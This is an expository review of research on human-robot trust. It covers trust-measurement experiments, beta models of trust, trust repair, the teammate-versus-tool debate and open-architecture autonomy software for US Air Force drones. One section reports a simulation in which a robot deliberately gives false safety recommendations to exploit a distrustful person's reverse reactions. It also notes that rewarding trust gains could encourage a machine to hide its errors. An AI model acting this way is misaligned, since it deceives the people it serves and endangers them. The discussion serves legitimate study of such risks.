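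Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues (2024), in *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, studied how such trust forms and breaks. They recruited 20 members of the public at a former department store in Bristol, as well as a police officer and a firefighter. Each participant imagined being a firefighter checking a building for gas leaks with two small wheeled rovers. They had to find and scan ten codes that stood for gas pipes. They could complete five alone, for one point each. The other five, worth five points each, required them to call a rover and wait while it pointed its camera at a second code for ten seconds. The rovers seemed autonomous, but two experimenters were driving them.

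For half of the participants, the rovers did not answer calls between the third and sixth minutes. The participant's tablet first showed a message about a possible communications problem. After each call, it then showed that the robot was unavailable. The researchers measured trust with a 14-question survey before and after the mission. They also logged messages and scans, tracked everyone's movements and interviewed the participants.

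*Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Webb, Milivojevic and colleagues, 2024) reports the trust scores from the same experiment. After the mission, trust averaged 60.5% in the group that had the interruption and 81.1% in the other, a statistically significant difference. Trust in the interrupted group had fallen from 73.3%, but with only 11 people this fall was not significant. The interrupted group also sent the rovers nearly three times as many messages, but this is weak evidence about trust because people tend to press a button again when nothing happens.

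The interviews show that some of the initial trust had little to do with the rovers' performance. The university had planned a failure for half the participants, but one participant reasoned that it would not have brought people in if it thought the machine might fail. Others preferred one rover because it seemed faster, although the two had identical hardware and moved at about the same speed.

The silence also changed how people explained the problem. One participant first assumed a signal problem or a busy robot, but began to wonder about the robots' integrity after three or four unanswered calls. Others found the robots rude or selfish. The change in integrity ratings was significantly more negative in the interrupted group, so a purely technical fault can damage moral trust as well as performance trust.

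Once the rovers started responding again, some participants regained part of their trust. One said they would return only to "half trust", because they now knew the robot could cut out for a long time. This seems sensible, since a robot that goes silent for three minutes during a gas search is less trustworthy than one that doesn't. A system that restored this person's trust to its old level would have made that trust less accurate.

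### Estimating trust from the machine's record

One way to estimate trust during a mission is to work from what the machine has done in front of the operator. The beta model represents trust as a probability curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Successes increase α and failures increase β. The predicted level of trust is the mean of the curve:

trust = α/(α + β).

Suppose both numbers start at 2, so trust is 0.50, and a success adds 1 to α while a failure adds 2 to β. After five successes, α is 7 and trust is 7/9, or 0.78. One failure then raises β to 4, and trust falls to 7/11, or 0.64. It takes seven more successes to bring trust back to 0.78. The model reproduces the common finding that failures affect trust more than successes do. It also makes trust steadier with experience, since one failure after 50 successes in a row lowers trust by 0.03 instead of 0.14.

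If the machine's reliability *r* stays constant, trust with these weights eventually settles at *r*/(*r* + 2(1 − *r*)), which is 0.82 for a machine that is right 90% of the time. If trust stands for the operator's estimate of the probability that the machine is right, this operator will end up underestimating it by eight points. With the coastguard's 90% threshold, the operator would go on checking any agent that was right less than about 95% of the time. More experience would not correct this, because the operator counts every failure twice.

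Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, fitted the starting values and the weights to each person separately. They used data from an experiment in which 39 people controlled four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. The drones also gave alerts that were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and participants reported their trust after each of 100 trials. Guo and Yang gave the model a person's first ten reports, every tenth report after that, and data from the other 38 people. Its predictions were typically off by 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older methods. With only every 25th report, the error rose to 0.085.

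For most participants, a failure affected trust more than a success did. Some people did not fit the model. Guo and Yang call one group "oscillators" because their trust swung widely, and another "disbelievers" because their trust stayed low throughout.

In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) model trust as responding differently when a machine performs better than its longer record than when it performs worse. In their study, 51 people supervised a simulated formation of robots searching for 30 survivors and reported changes in their trust as they went. For about 59% of them, trust rose and fell at broadly similar rates. About 33% lost trust quickly and regained it slowly, and about 8%, or four people, lost trust slowly and regained it quickly.

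The researchers fitted their models to one session and tested them on a second. Models of these three groups had smaller maximum errors than a single model of everyone. For the two smaller groups, the group models also had smaller maximum errors than models of each individual, which had followed the quirks of the first session too closely. A machine might therefore only need to identify which group a new operator belongs to.

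Simulations of whole teams are less precise. When Kalluri compared simulated results with a meta-analysis of real experiments, four of the eight correlations fell within the expected range, although their ranking was broadly right. Kalluri also found that trust was highest with the least reliable robot, but this reflects the starting values. Trust started at 70 in that scenario and at 20 in the most productive one. Over about 33 simulated hours, it rose by about 3 points with the unreliable robot and 18 with the reliable one.

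Guo and Yang acknowledge that their model needs immediate data on whether each task has succeeded, which is often unavailable in the field. The operator may also disagree with the machine's record of the outcome. If one of Search's jets cuts a corner to cover more ground, its software may record a success while the pilot sees a fault. The model would then predict that the pilot's trust would rise when it was falling.

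### Repair and dampening

In *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*, De Visser, Momen and colleagues call raising trust that is too low "repair" and lowering trust that is too high "dampening". They distinguish passive calibration, in which teammates watch each other and adjust, from active calibration, in which teammates deliberately try to influence the process.

Attempts to repair trust are often verbal. Webb and Hunt cite a review which found that apologies work better soon after the failure and that explanations help less when the failure is severe. Promises had inconsistent effects, and no method was best overall. Kalluri cites an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored a robot's standing after three failures. Researchers have paid less attention to dampening trust, for example with a timely warning that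 the next task may be too hard for the robot. De Visser and colleagues concede that repair, dampening and explanation do not always work, and call for models that better predict their effects.

Webb and Hunt suggest choosing among methods according to studies of how effective they are, so it also matters how those studies measure effectiveness. A study that scores a method by how far trust recovers would count full recovery after the Bristol interruption as a success, even though the robots had given people a good reason for doubt. A better test is whether people go on to rely on the robot where it is likely to succeed and check it where it isn't. A true explanation can pass that test, because someone who learns that a robot loses its signal behind a certain wall can plan around the wall. An apology gives no information about when the robot will next fail, so it could restore trust without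 making that trust any more accurate.

### Trust across a team and an organisation

A team contains many trusting relationships. Webb and Hunt use Huang and colleagues' term "distributed dynamic team trust" for the changing trust between all the people, robots and software agents in a team. A team of one pilot and four jets has 20 such relationships, counting each direction separately. Commanders and engineers add more. Trust can also pass from one member to another. If a pilot trusts a colleague who trusts a particular jet, the pilot is likely to trust that jet before flying with it.

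Webb and Hunt propose to calculate this second-hand trust from the network of relationships and use it as evidence in each member's own estimate. That would help when people have no direct experience of a machine, but it can also count the same event more than once. If a colleague doubts a jet because the pilot mentioned an odd turn, adding those doubts to the pilot's estimate would count that turn twice.

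The US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) identifies trust that spreads through a network as a research gap. Its main criticism is that many studies treat trust as reliance on a machine or compliance with its advice, and leave out the organisation around the operator and the way people and machines settle which goals to pursue. An AI may have wider information than the operator, and so act in a way that conflicts with the operator's goals. The operator may then distrust it even though it performs well. Making the machine more reliable would not solve this, because the disagreement is about goals.

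The committee also suggests measuring cooperation, such as whether a team member gives something up to help the team. It wants researchers to study distrust separately from trust. One operator might doubt a jet because it flies badly, and another because an enemy may have hacked it. Both could give the jet the same low score, but a run of good flying would reassure only the first.

The National Academies' committee also warns that calibrated trust does not guarantee good performance. If the operator and the machine are weak on the same cases, knowing where the machine is weak helps little, because the operator can't do better there.

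Webb and Hunt's framework addresses some of these criticisms. It includes commanders and other interested parties, and people, not robots, decide which goals come first when values conflict. It doesn't settle what to do when the operator and the commander disagree about how much trust is enough.

### When the machine steers its supervisor

A robot that bases its actions on an estimate of its supervisor's trust may do best by misleading the supervisor. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, show this in a simulation. A robot enters a series of sites ahead of a person, scans each for threats and recommends whether the person should wear heavy protective gear. The gear slows the person down, but going without it harms their health if there is a threat. The robot's planning software chooses recommendations that limit both the delay and the harm,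 and tracks the person's trust with a beta model.

The outcome depends on what a person with little trust in the robot does. In one version of the simulation, the person ignores the robot and relies on the intelligence they received before the mission. In the other, the person does the opposite of what the robot recommends. Suppose trust is 0.2 and the robot's scan points to a threat. Four times out of five, the person will go without the gear if the robot recommends it and wear it if the robot recommends going without. The software therefore favours the false recommendation that no gear is needed. When the person then finds a threat, trust falls further, which makes a false recommendation even more effective at the next site.

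Guo and colleagues' remedy is to add a reward whenever the robot's action increases trust, with the largest rewards early in the mission. In the simulation, this corrected the manipulation without much loss of performance. But the simulated robot can gain trust only by being right. A real machine could also gain it by hiding an error or sounding confident, and the same reward would then encourage deception. The simulation involved no real people, and it assumes that distrustful operators do the opposite of what they are told, based on reports of how people behave towards each other.

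Proponents also reply that manipulation is self-defeating, because it eventually leads people to stop using the robot. This argument is more persuasive when a robot works with the same operator for years than when it joins a rescue team formed for one day. Proponents do not want trust to be as high as possible, either. Guo and colleagues cite an experiment with people in which a robot that maximised trust did not necessarily improve the team's performance.

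Webb and Hunt's framework offers better protection. People agree beforehand on when the robot should hand back control, a command centre can see the trust estimates, and people can review the logs afterwards. Some ways of changing trust also carry little risk of deceiving anyone. For example, a robot can lower its operator's trust by truthfully warning that it has never trained in heavy smoke.

Deciding what level of trust to aim for is harder. Williams and colleagues hope that a machine will one day guide its supervisor's trust to "an appropriate equilibrium". Its designers could set that level only if they knew how reliable the machine was in the situation at hand, and nobody knows that when the situation is new.

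### Noisy signs of trust

Webb and colleagues looked for a way to gauge trust without asking people. They measured how closely each person's walking speed varied with that of any rover within two metres. In the interrupted group, people whose speed varied less closely with the blue rover's after the interruption also tended to lose more trust, with a correlation of 0.65. The correlation for the red rover was 0.42 and not significant, and the uninterrupted group showed no significant correlation for either rover.

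This evidence is weak. If movement and trust were unrelated, four independent tests would still give at least one significant result about 19% of the time. With ten people, the true correlation for the blue rover could be anywhere from nearly zero to about 0.9. The survey also measured trust in the robots in general, so it cannot show how much trust people lost in each rover.

Physiological signs are ambiguous too. Webb and Hunt list heart rate as a measure of trust, but also suggest using it to judge how dangerous the surroundings are. They note that people may fix their gaze for longer either when they feel secure or when they feel uncertain. Centeio Jorge, van Zoelen and colleagues (2024), in *Appropriate context-dependent artificial trust in human-machine teamwork*, say that measures such as brain and heart recordings are not valid in real teamwork conditions. Members of an improvised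 rescue team are also unlikely to be wearing the sensors.

Even software that relied on a fairly good sign of lost trust would raise many false alarms if sharp drops in trust were rare. Suppose that trust drops sharply in 2% of the minutes of a mission, and that the software catches 80% of these drops but also raises an alarm in 10% of the other minutes. In 1,000 minutes it would raise 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones. If each alarm led to an apology or a handover, the system would distract the operator far more often than it helped.

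In reply, Webb and Hunt propose combining many signs, adjusting their weights after each mission, and treating a change in movement as an early warning that trust may be slipping. They also plan to test a more direct sign, which is whether a person chooses to give a task to the robot or do it themselves. Combining signs helps most when their errors are independent, but danger can change a person's pulse, gaze and movement at once. A choice to delegate is clearer evidence, although a busy operator may delegate to a machine they distrust. Webb and Hunt accept that these measures need further research.

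Handing back control also requires the machine to estimate whether its human teammate is able and willing to do the task, an estimate that Centeio Jorge and colleagues call "artificial trust". They review several methods of calculating it and report that none has yet succeeded in tests with people. Without this estimate, a robot that detects falling trust might hand a difficult task to an operator who is too tired or too busy to do it.

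## The dispute over treating machines as teammates, tools or working animals

Webb and Hunt propose handing control back and forth during a mission, which assumes that the operator and the robot form a team. Many researchers reject that assumption. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of work on human-AI collaboration, traces the disagreement to two early visions of computing. In 1960 J. C. R. Licklider imagined the computer as a colleague that would join people in making decisions. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart imagined it as a means of extending human abilities, with people in control. The debate continues, and Naikar and colleagues devoted a set of essays to it in *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025).

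The choice of analogy could affect how a pilot interprets the odd turn described earlier. A pilot who thinks of the jet as a wingman may assume it had a reason to turn. One who thinks of it as a tool may look for a fault, and one who thinks of it as a working dog may ask whether it usually behaves like this in that kind of airspace.

### The teammate view

Most researchers who call a machine a teammate mean that the work depends on both the person and the machine, not that the machine resembles a person. In *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), James McCarthy of the company Sonalysts put the title's question to fellow members of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. He distinguishes automation, which people must supervise, from autonomous systems, which make decisions within a certain field and can respond to new problems there. He thinks people can begin to see an autonomous system as a teammate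 if it can also coordinate and cooperate.

Nancy Cooke of Arizona State University replied that a teammate is a member of a team whose members depend on each other, have different roles and work towards a common goal, and that a machine can meet this definition. She suggested thinking of machine teammates as members of another species, and stressed that calling a machine a teammate does not put it in control. She considered the term useful because it lets designers draw on what researchers know about how human teams form and work.

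Shared goals are not enough without communication. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) cites Johnson and colleagues, who require that the people on a team be able to see what the machine is doing, predict what it will do next and direct it. On the CCA test flight, Search could see the inappropriate turn and direct the aircraft onto another heading, but he had not predicted the turn. The machine also needs information about the operator's intentions so that it can take them into account. In *AI as Teammate or Tool?*, Samu, Khan and colleagues (2026) review research on decision support and conclude that an active teammate must share a mental model with its human partner, and that the two must be able to renegotiate authority as the situation changes. They find that current AI systems remain largely passive because designers have concentrated on making systems explain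 themselves.

Researchers still disagree about whether a machine that met Johnson's requirements would be a teammate. The team would not necessarily do well, either. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker* cites a finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that people and AI together performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

Christopher Miller, a scientist at the company Smart Information Flow Technologies, gave McCarthy a different reason for using the word: people already treat complex machines as teammates. He blames himself when he hits his thumb with a hammer, but he is more likely to blame a computer or robot that disrupts the team's work. Miller concludes that researchers should at least allow the idea. Opponents of the word agree that people have this habit but think researchers should not encourage it.

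### The tool view

In *Can AI Make the Team*, published in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni says that calling AI a partner is a mistake because it treats AI as human. He argues that people must consider a colleague's feelings, but with a machine only the answers matter. In *AI is not an agent*, Anoush Margaryan (2025), a professor and visiting researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, likewise rejects the historian Yuval Harari's claim that AI is an agent and not a tool, and calls this way of thinking erroneous but increasingly dominant. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman prefers to call AI a "supertool".

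Etzioni's point matters for trust because a pilot whose human wingman makes a mistake may take into account the wingman's loyalty, effort and good intentions. A pilot who gives a machine the same credit will trust it more than its record justifies.

Supporters of the tool view also fear that the word "teammate" blurs responsibility. Unlike a human member, a machine can't take a share of the blame when a team fails, so people must take it all. A team that thinks of the machine as a member may fail to decide which people. Richter and Schwabe (2025), in *There is no AI in Team*, describe a related problem with AI that works unseen inside a team's software. Team members may be unable to tell people's contributions from those the AI influenced, and so may not know who should answer for a decision.

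Calling a machine a "tool" does not prevent overtrust. Crews trusted the Airbus autopilot and the cruise ship's navigation system too much, although both were ordinary automation. Lee and See list both cases as examples of misuse. Michael Rayo of Ohio State University, another contributor to McCarthy's discussion, thinks "tool" is also dangerous because it hides how a machine affects its operator's thinking. Unlike a hammer, software that interprets sensor data can steer a pilot's attention towards one threat and away from another. Rayo prefers to design for "joint activity", and asks how people and machines together detect, interpret and respond to events.

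### Wood's handlers

Wood argues that people should see themselves as handlers of autonomous systems, not users. Because people cannot follow how an opaque AI system reaches its decisions, they cannot be sure what it will do the way a carpenter can be sure of a hammer. He therefore considers it risky, and perhaps negligent, to treat such a system as a tool.

He also rejects two other comparisons from writing on military AI. Some authors liken autonomous weapons to child soldiers, but this evokes the moral horror of sending children to war and overstates how unpredictable the weapons are, since the laws of war already rule out weapons whose effects soldiers can't control. Others describe human and machine as a centaur, fused into one fighter. Wood thinks this image has helped people design better teams but hides the most worrying cases, in which a system acts without its human partner and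 perhaps against that person's wishes.

A military working dog is a better comparison, he argues. Its body limits what it can do, as hardware limits a machine, and its training shapes how it behaves, as software does. A hunting retriever told to fetch will bolt through whatever is in its way, while a guide dog will first make sure the person it is leading is safe. Armies have long used dogs without fully understanding or controlling them. They rely on handlers, who learn to sense when a dog may misbehave and when it is safe to take it off the leash.

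Wood uses the comparison to argue that trust doesn't require transparency, since people trust each other without seeing into each other's minds. Engineers have tried to make AI systems explain their decisions, but an explanation helps only if the operator trusts it, and a system that gives misleading explanations may be less trustworthy than one that gives none. If an opaque system worked as intended in every test and always held back when a target was unclear, soldiers could reasonably consider it capable, reliable and even ethical, though the word is somewhat awkward.

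Wood wants familiarity instead of transparency. He notes that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do. The example also shows a danger of relying on familiarity, because the owner may be wrong. Wood concedes that familiarity doesn't always make owners good at predicting what an animal will do, and that prediction takes some technical knowledge. But he says that owners who know their animals well notice when something is "off".

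The reliance rule shows why this sense could be valuable as a check that takes very little effort. Suppose an uncaught error is 100 times as bad as the effort of a full check. A full check that catches every error is then worthwhile if the machine is right less than 99% of the time. A feeling that something is wrong might take one twentieth of the effort and catch only one error in five, but it would still be worthwhile if the machine is right less than 99.75% of the time. Wood gives no figures for how many errors a handler would sense in time, or how often the handler would sense an error that wasn't there.

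To build familiarity, Wood would involve handlers from the training stage onwards. They would learn what data the system trained on and what mistakes it tended to make, and try to trick or break it. In the field, an officer could order a handler to carry out a strike, but the handler would decide whether using the system was lawful and stop the strike if it wasn't. Afterwards, the handler would help technicians find faults and have a say in any retraining.

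This arrangement is also Wood's answer to the "responsibility gap", the fear that no one will be to blame when an autonomous weapon causes unlawful harm, because no person chose the act and the machine can't be held responsible. A dog's handler is responsible for the dog's mistakes because the handler must allow for them when deciding whether to take off the muzzle. In the same way, the handler of an AI system is responsible for what it does.

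The rule makes clear who is responsible, but it is fair only if the handler could have foreseen or prevented the harm. Harm is harder to foresee with an autonomous jet than with a dog, because a software update can change how the jet behaves between flights. A say in retraining would give the handler some warning, but a pilot supervising four jets in combat would still have much less chance to step in than a soldier with one dog.

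Wood himself lists several places where the comparison breaks down:

- **Spread of errors.** A dog's mistake affects one dog, but a networked AI system can pass a fault on to many aircraft. Wood therefore wants much closer ties between these systems and their handlers than dogs need.
- **Causes of errors.** Dogs make mistakes out of fear or frenzy. AI systems make them because of programming errors, jamming or bad training data, so a handler has to watch for different signs, and a single mistake is more likely to reveal a wider fault.
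- **Attachment.** Armies want machines that they can afford to lose. Wood cites news reports of a soldier who brought a bomb-disposal robot to a repair shop in tears and asked the staff to put "Scooby-Doo" back together, and of another who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot.
- **Sincerity.** A dog can show sincerity to its handler, but it is unclear how an AI system could, and handlers may see any signs of it as mere programming.

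Wood's remedy for attachment is to pair the handler with a program that can move from one aircraft to another, so that losing an aircraft does not mean losing the partner. But by his own account, hardware shapes what a system can do, and a handler would have to relearn some of how the program behaves in each new type of aircraft. He also acknowledges a worry that comparing AI to familiar animals might lead people to examine it less closely and trust it too much, and he calls for psychological research on this.

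Despite these differences, Wood concludes that handlers should eventually come to see AI systems as collaborators with whom they pursue goals. He does not claim that the systems are agents, but he thinks handlers who see them as collaborators will allow for the systems' independence while remembering that they themselves are in charge and responsible. His proposal is therefore close to Cooke's idea of a teammate from another species, with more emphasis on who gives the orders.

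### What a label changes

Researchers can test the effect of calling a machine a teammate or a tool by describing the same machine to different people under different names. They can measure trust, reliance and acceptance. Acceptance means finding a machine useful and easy to work with, and intending to use it. The results depend on which outcome they measure, because a change that improves one can worsen another. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker* cites research in which people who had to think for themselves first were less likely to rely on AI when they shouldn't, but also liked the tool less.

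*What's in a Name?* (Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson, 2026) predicted that the label would work through "mind perception", which is how far people believe something has a mind. Its two parts are agency, such as planning and pursuing goals, and conscious experience, such as having feelings.

They first surveyed 751 US employees who used AI at work at least once a week. Employees who saw their AI as a teammate tended to attribute more of a mind to it, and those who attributed more agency to it found it more useful and easier to use. The survey can't show which belief came first.

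In the second study, 485 students read about a person or an AI joining their team, introduced as either a "teammate" or a "support". The students rated the AI's agency at 4.68 on a seven-point scale when it was a teammate and 4.35 when it was a support, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The label did not significantly change how much conscious experience they attributed to the AI or how they saw the human newcomer.

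The third study, of 505 students, compared the labels "teammate" and "tool" for an AI newcomer. Students attributed more agency and conscious experience to the AI when it was called a teammate. The researchers then separated the label's effect on acceptance into the part that worked through perceived agency and the part that remained after accounting for mind perception.

| Outcome | Effect of "teammate" through perceived agency | Remaining effect | Sum |
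|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | +0.10 | −0.27 | −0.17 |
| Ease of interaction | +0.09 | −0.42 | −0.33 |
| Intention to interact | +0.13 | −0.35 | −0.22 |

The sums suggest that the "teammate" label made the AI slightly less acceptable overall, though they leave out any effect through perceived conscious experience. The label had no significant simple correlation with two of the three outcomes. It also raised trust slightly through mind perception, with trust in the AI's competence rising by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale through perceived agency, and trust in its care and concern rising by 0.13 through perceived conscious experience.

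These numbers are tentative because the researchers randomly assigned the labels but not the students' beliefs about the AI's mind. The split between the two columns is right only if nothing else influenced both those beliefs and acceptance. The researchers also removed nearly half of the original participants in each experiment, mostly for failing attention checks. Harris-Watson and colleagues report that the negative effects did not appear consistently across their studies and suggest "support" as a safer label. In Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?* (2026), Harris-Watson says that "teammate" could backfire if employees feel that their organisation is devaluing them.

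In a German experiment, calling an AI a teammate instead of a tool hardly changed how people saw it. Hoffmann, Wollstein, Zimber and colleagues (2026), in *Working With AI*, asked people to imagine a working day in recruitment or science, 81 with an AI tool and 65 with an AI teammate. Participants then rated the AI from 1 (tool) to 100 (teammate). Both groups saw it mainly as a tool, and their averages of 27.7 and 30.6 did not differ significantly.

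Participants who did see the AI as more of a teammate felt much more team cohesion with it, with a correlation of 0.80. The researchers acknowledge that, with a correlation this high, the two questionnaires may partly measure the same thing. They turned to participants' perceptions only after the labels had not produced the expected differences. The result therefore can't show that an organisation would increase cohesion by calling its software a teammate.

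A machine's behaviour may affect how people see it more than its name does. Hoffmann and colleagues cite an experiment by Tokadlı and Dorneich in which people found an AI more like a teammate when it signalled its actions within their work environment than when it worked on a separate screen. Participants in Hoffmann and colleagues' own study only read a story, whereas operators who work with a machine for months would have far more evidence for judging it.

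A label may also change how operators judge themselves. Guillory, Nastasi and colleagues (2026), in research for the US Navy's submarine medical laboratory, found that people thought they were more accurate when their technology had the role of "tool" rather than "teammate". The abstract does not include their actual accuracy. If they were not more accurate, the label "tool" could encourage operators to take credit for the machine's successes and override it too often.

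None of these experiments measured reliance, because participants never had to decide whether to let a real machine act unchecked. Harris-Watson and colleagues mention earlier research in which retirement-home residents were more likely to use a robot if they thought it had less agency. That research comes closer to measuring behaviour, but people can use a robot and still check what it does. The evidence so far shows that a label can slightly change trust and acceptance, sometimes in opposite directions, but not whether it changes reliance.

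This gap matters because the two sides make opposite predictions. Supporters of the tool view expect operators to check a "teammate" too little, while Wood expects people who think of an AI system as a tool to be careless about what it might do on its own. Experimenters could test these predictions by giving two groups of operators the same simulated jets under different names, planting errors, and counting how many each group caught.

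### The label and the authority

What an organisation calls a machine is a separate decision from what it lets the machine do without human approval. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a handbook chapter, recommends "human-led collaboration", in which AI is a collaborator but people set the goals, make the final decisions and can intervene. By contrast, most people would call an autopilot a tool, although it can fly an aircraft for hours. Some researchers combine the two decisions by calling a machine a teammate only if it has a minimum level of autonomy.

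In the reliance rule, calling the machine a teammate, tool or working animal does not change the probability that it is right, the loss from checking it or the loss from an error. Its authority to act can change the loss from an error and the chance of catching the error in time. In the coastguard example, letting the agent act for itself raised the losses, although it was no less accurate.

The authority given to a machine should therefore determine how reliable it must be before operators trust it, and evidence about its performance should determine whether it meets that standard. Suppose that an uncaught heading error is 10 times as bad as having to make a check, and an uncaught weapon-release error is 10,000 times as bad. A jet would need to be right more than 90% of the time for the pilot to leave its headings unchecked, and more than 99.99% of the time for its weapon releases. The pilot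 might reasonably trust the same software with headings but not with weapons, whether the squadron calls it a wingman or a tool.

Operators may also read too much into the authority a machine is given. A pilot may assume, perhaps wrongly, that commanders have tested any task they allow a jet to perform alone, just as the Bristol participant took the university's invitation as a sign that the robot would work.

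A label can still affect trust indirectly, by changing the operator's estimate of how often the machine is right. But a label carries no information about performance, so it can make that estimate more accurate only by luck. Even then, *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* would not count the resulting trust as appropriate, because the machine's trustworthiness did not cause it.

Several people who take neither side want to drop the dispute, for similar reasons. In Canadian HR Reporter's *AI as 'teammate'?*, a lecturer named Keyhani says organisations should ask how much autonomy they are willing to give AI and who will take responsibility. Stephen Gilbert of Iowa State University told McCarthy that what matters is an accurate mental model of what a machine can do, which people must revise when its software changes. Bruni and colleagues, who build such systems, call the debate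 "quite sterile" and, in *Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate*, propose the metaphor of a "sidekick", which does some work itself and helps others do theirs. They say this idea led to new designs in intelligence analysis, aircraft maintenance and missile defence. The metaphor may well help designers, but it is no more useful than "teammate" to an operator deciding whether to check a particular turn.

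### Whether people can trust machines at all

Some philosophers object that people can rely on machines but can't trust them. Annette Baier distinguished the two by noting that people are disappointed when a thing they rely on fails, but may feel betrayed when a person they trust fails them. Mark Ryan argued in 2020 that AI has no emotions and can't bear responsibility for its actions, so what people call trust in AI is only reliance. Researchers who study teams have made similar points. Harris-Watson and colleagues cite Groom and Nass, who say that AI has no personal needs, and Carter-Browne and colleagues, who say that it lacks human qualities such as vulnerability.

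One reply is that the field defines trust differently. Lee and See's account requires the operator to be vulnerable, not the machine. It also uses "reliance" for behaviour, so researchers need another word for the attitude behind it. They could call that attitude "confidence" without changing the reliance rule.

Wood answers by drawing on the distinction between performance trust and moral trust. An operator can have grounds to expect a machine to be capable and reliable without believing it has feelings or intentions. People may even call a machine ethical if it consistently shows restraint. Wood is much less confident about sincerity, where he comes close to agreeing with the objectors.

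However, the objection describes a real mistake. Participants in the Bristol experiment called unresponsive rovers rude or selfish, as they would a colleague who let them down. A machine that apologises after a failure encourages the same reaction, even though it has no regret.

The objection does not rule out moral trust in the people behind the machine. If a jet strikes civilians because its manufacturer skipped tests of the safeguards, the pilot has good reason to feel betrayed by the manufacturer. An operator who relies on an autonomous system is usually also trusting the people who designed, tested and updated it.

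## The case for spreading trust across replaceable components

Pilots don't choose the companies that build and update their autonomous jets, and supporters of replaceable components don't want them to depend on a single company. Some of their arguments are about the operator's trust in the machine, and others are about an institution's dependence on a supplier, meaning how much the institution would lose without that company.

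Trust and dependence don't always go together. An air force may depend completely on a company whose managers it distrusts, because nobody else can update the software on its jets. Its pilots may still trust that software because the jets fly well, while its purchasing office judges the company by its prices, its contracts and who owns the designs.

Strong dependence on one supplier is called vendor lock. A customer saves money by switching only if its present supplier charges more than a rival's price plus the cost of switching, which includes adapting the rival's product, testing it and retraining people. If switching costs $200 million, the present supplier can charge up to $200 million more than its rival before the customer has a financial reason to leave. If a standard connection cuts the cost of switching to $20 million, the supplier can charge only up to $20 million more.

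Dependence on one program can also affect pilots. If they find that it turns badly near the corners of patrol areas, a service that can't replace it has to wait for a fix, give the jets a narrower role or stop flying them.

### How a modular open architecture works

A modular open architecture is a design with published interfaces, so that one supplier's component can replace another's. An interface specifies which messages two components exchange and what the messages mean. The US Air Force's standard for the software that flies its CCAs is the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). The Air Force's earlier Skyborg project had experimented with software independent of the aircraft from at least 2018.

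A CCA and its controls have four main parts.

| Part | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Airframe | Carries the engine, sensors and weapons | General Atomics YFQ-42A, Anduril YFQ-44A |
| Flight autonomy | Keeps the aircraft flying safely | Software that comes with each aircraft |
| Mission autonomy | Turns an operator's orders into manoeuvres | Collins Aerospace's Sidekick, Shield AI's Hivemind, Anduril's Lattice |
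| Operator interface | Sends orders to the aircraft | Cockpit tablet, ground console |

The main boundary in A-GRA is between flight autonomy and mission autonomy. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, every compliant aircraft must have its own flight autonomy, and every compliant mission program must be able to connect to it. When an operator orders a take-off, the mission program passes the order to the flight software, which carries it out. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the Air Force unit that experiments with these aircraft, calls mission autonomy "essentially the pilot in the seat".

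The operator's controls can be a separate component too. Australian Aviation's *US Air Force demonstrates manned-unmanned teaming capabilities* describes an earlier test in which an F-22 pilot directed a General Atomics MQ-20, an older uncrewed jet, from a tablet-like device designed to work with different aircraft. L3Harris supplied the radios.

The US government owns A-GRA. If an aircraft manufacturer owned the interfaces, it could charge rivals for access or change the messages whenever a competitor's software began to work well. Open Arsenal's web page for the standard, *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, describes the interfaces as non-proprietary and calls the purchasing strategy "Mission Autonomy Sold Separately".

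Making a component replaceable takes more than a published interface. Both sides must also interpret each message the same way, since a program that sends headings measured from true north will misdirect an aircraft that reads them as magnetic. The replacement must not need anything the interface leaves out, such as a sensor feed that only the original supplier knows how to read. The flight software has to keep the aircraft safe whichever program sends the commands, and the customer needs the legal right to install the replacement.

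A standard saves more work as the number of aircraft and programs grows. Without one, engineers have to adapt each program to each aircraft, so three aircraft and five programs need 15 adaptations. With one, they adapt each aircraft and each program to the standard once, for a total of eight. With two aircraft and two programs, both methods take four. Estimates of the remaining work differ. Ben Bradley of Shield AI told Air & Space Forces Magazine that adapting Hivemind to a new aircraft takes weeks, while Open Arsenal promises swaps "in hours rather than months". The shorter time may apply only to aircraft on which engineers have already installed and tested the program.

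### The 2026 flights

In February 2026 the Air Force announced that it had paired Collins with General Atomics and Shield AI with Anduril for flight tests. Collins's Sidekick software flew General Atomics' YFQ-42A that month. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026), the crew activated Sidekick from a ground console, and the aircraft carried out a human operator's commands for more than four hours.

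On 24 February, Anduril's YFQ-44A switched mission programs in flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. The aircraft flew to a designated point, where Hivemind took over and completed a series of tests. It then switched to Lattice, which repeated the tests before the aircraft landed. Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ test aircraft has made a similar switch, from Hivemind back to Northrop's own program, Prism.

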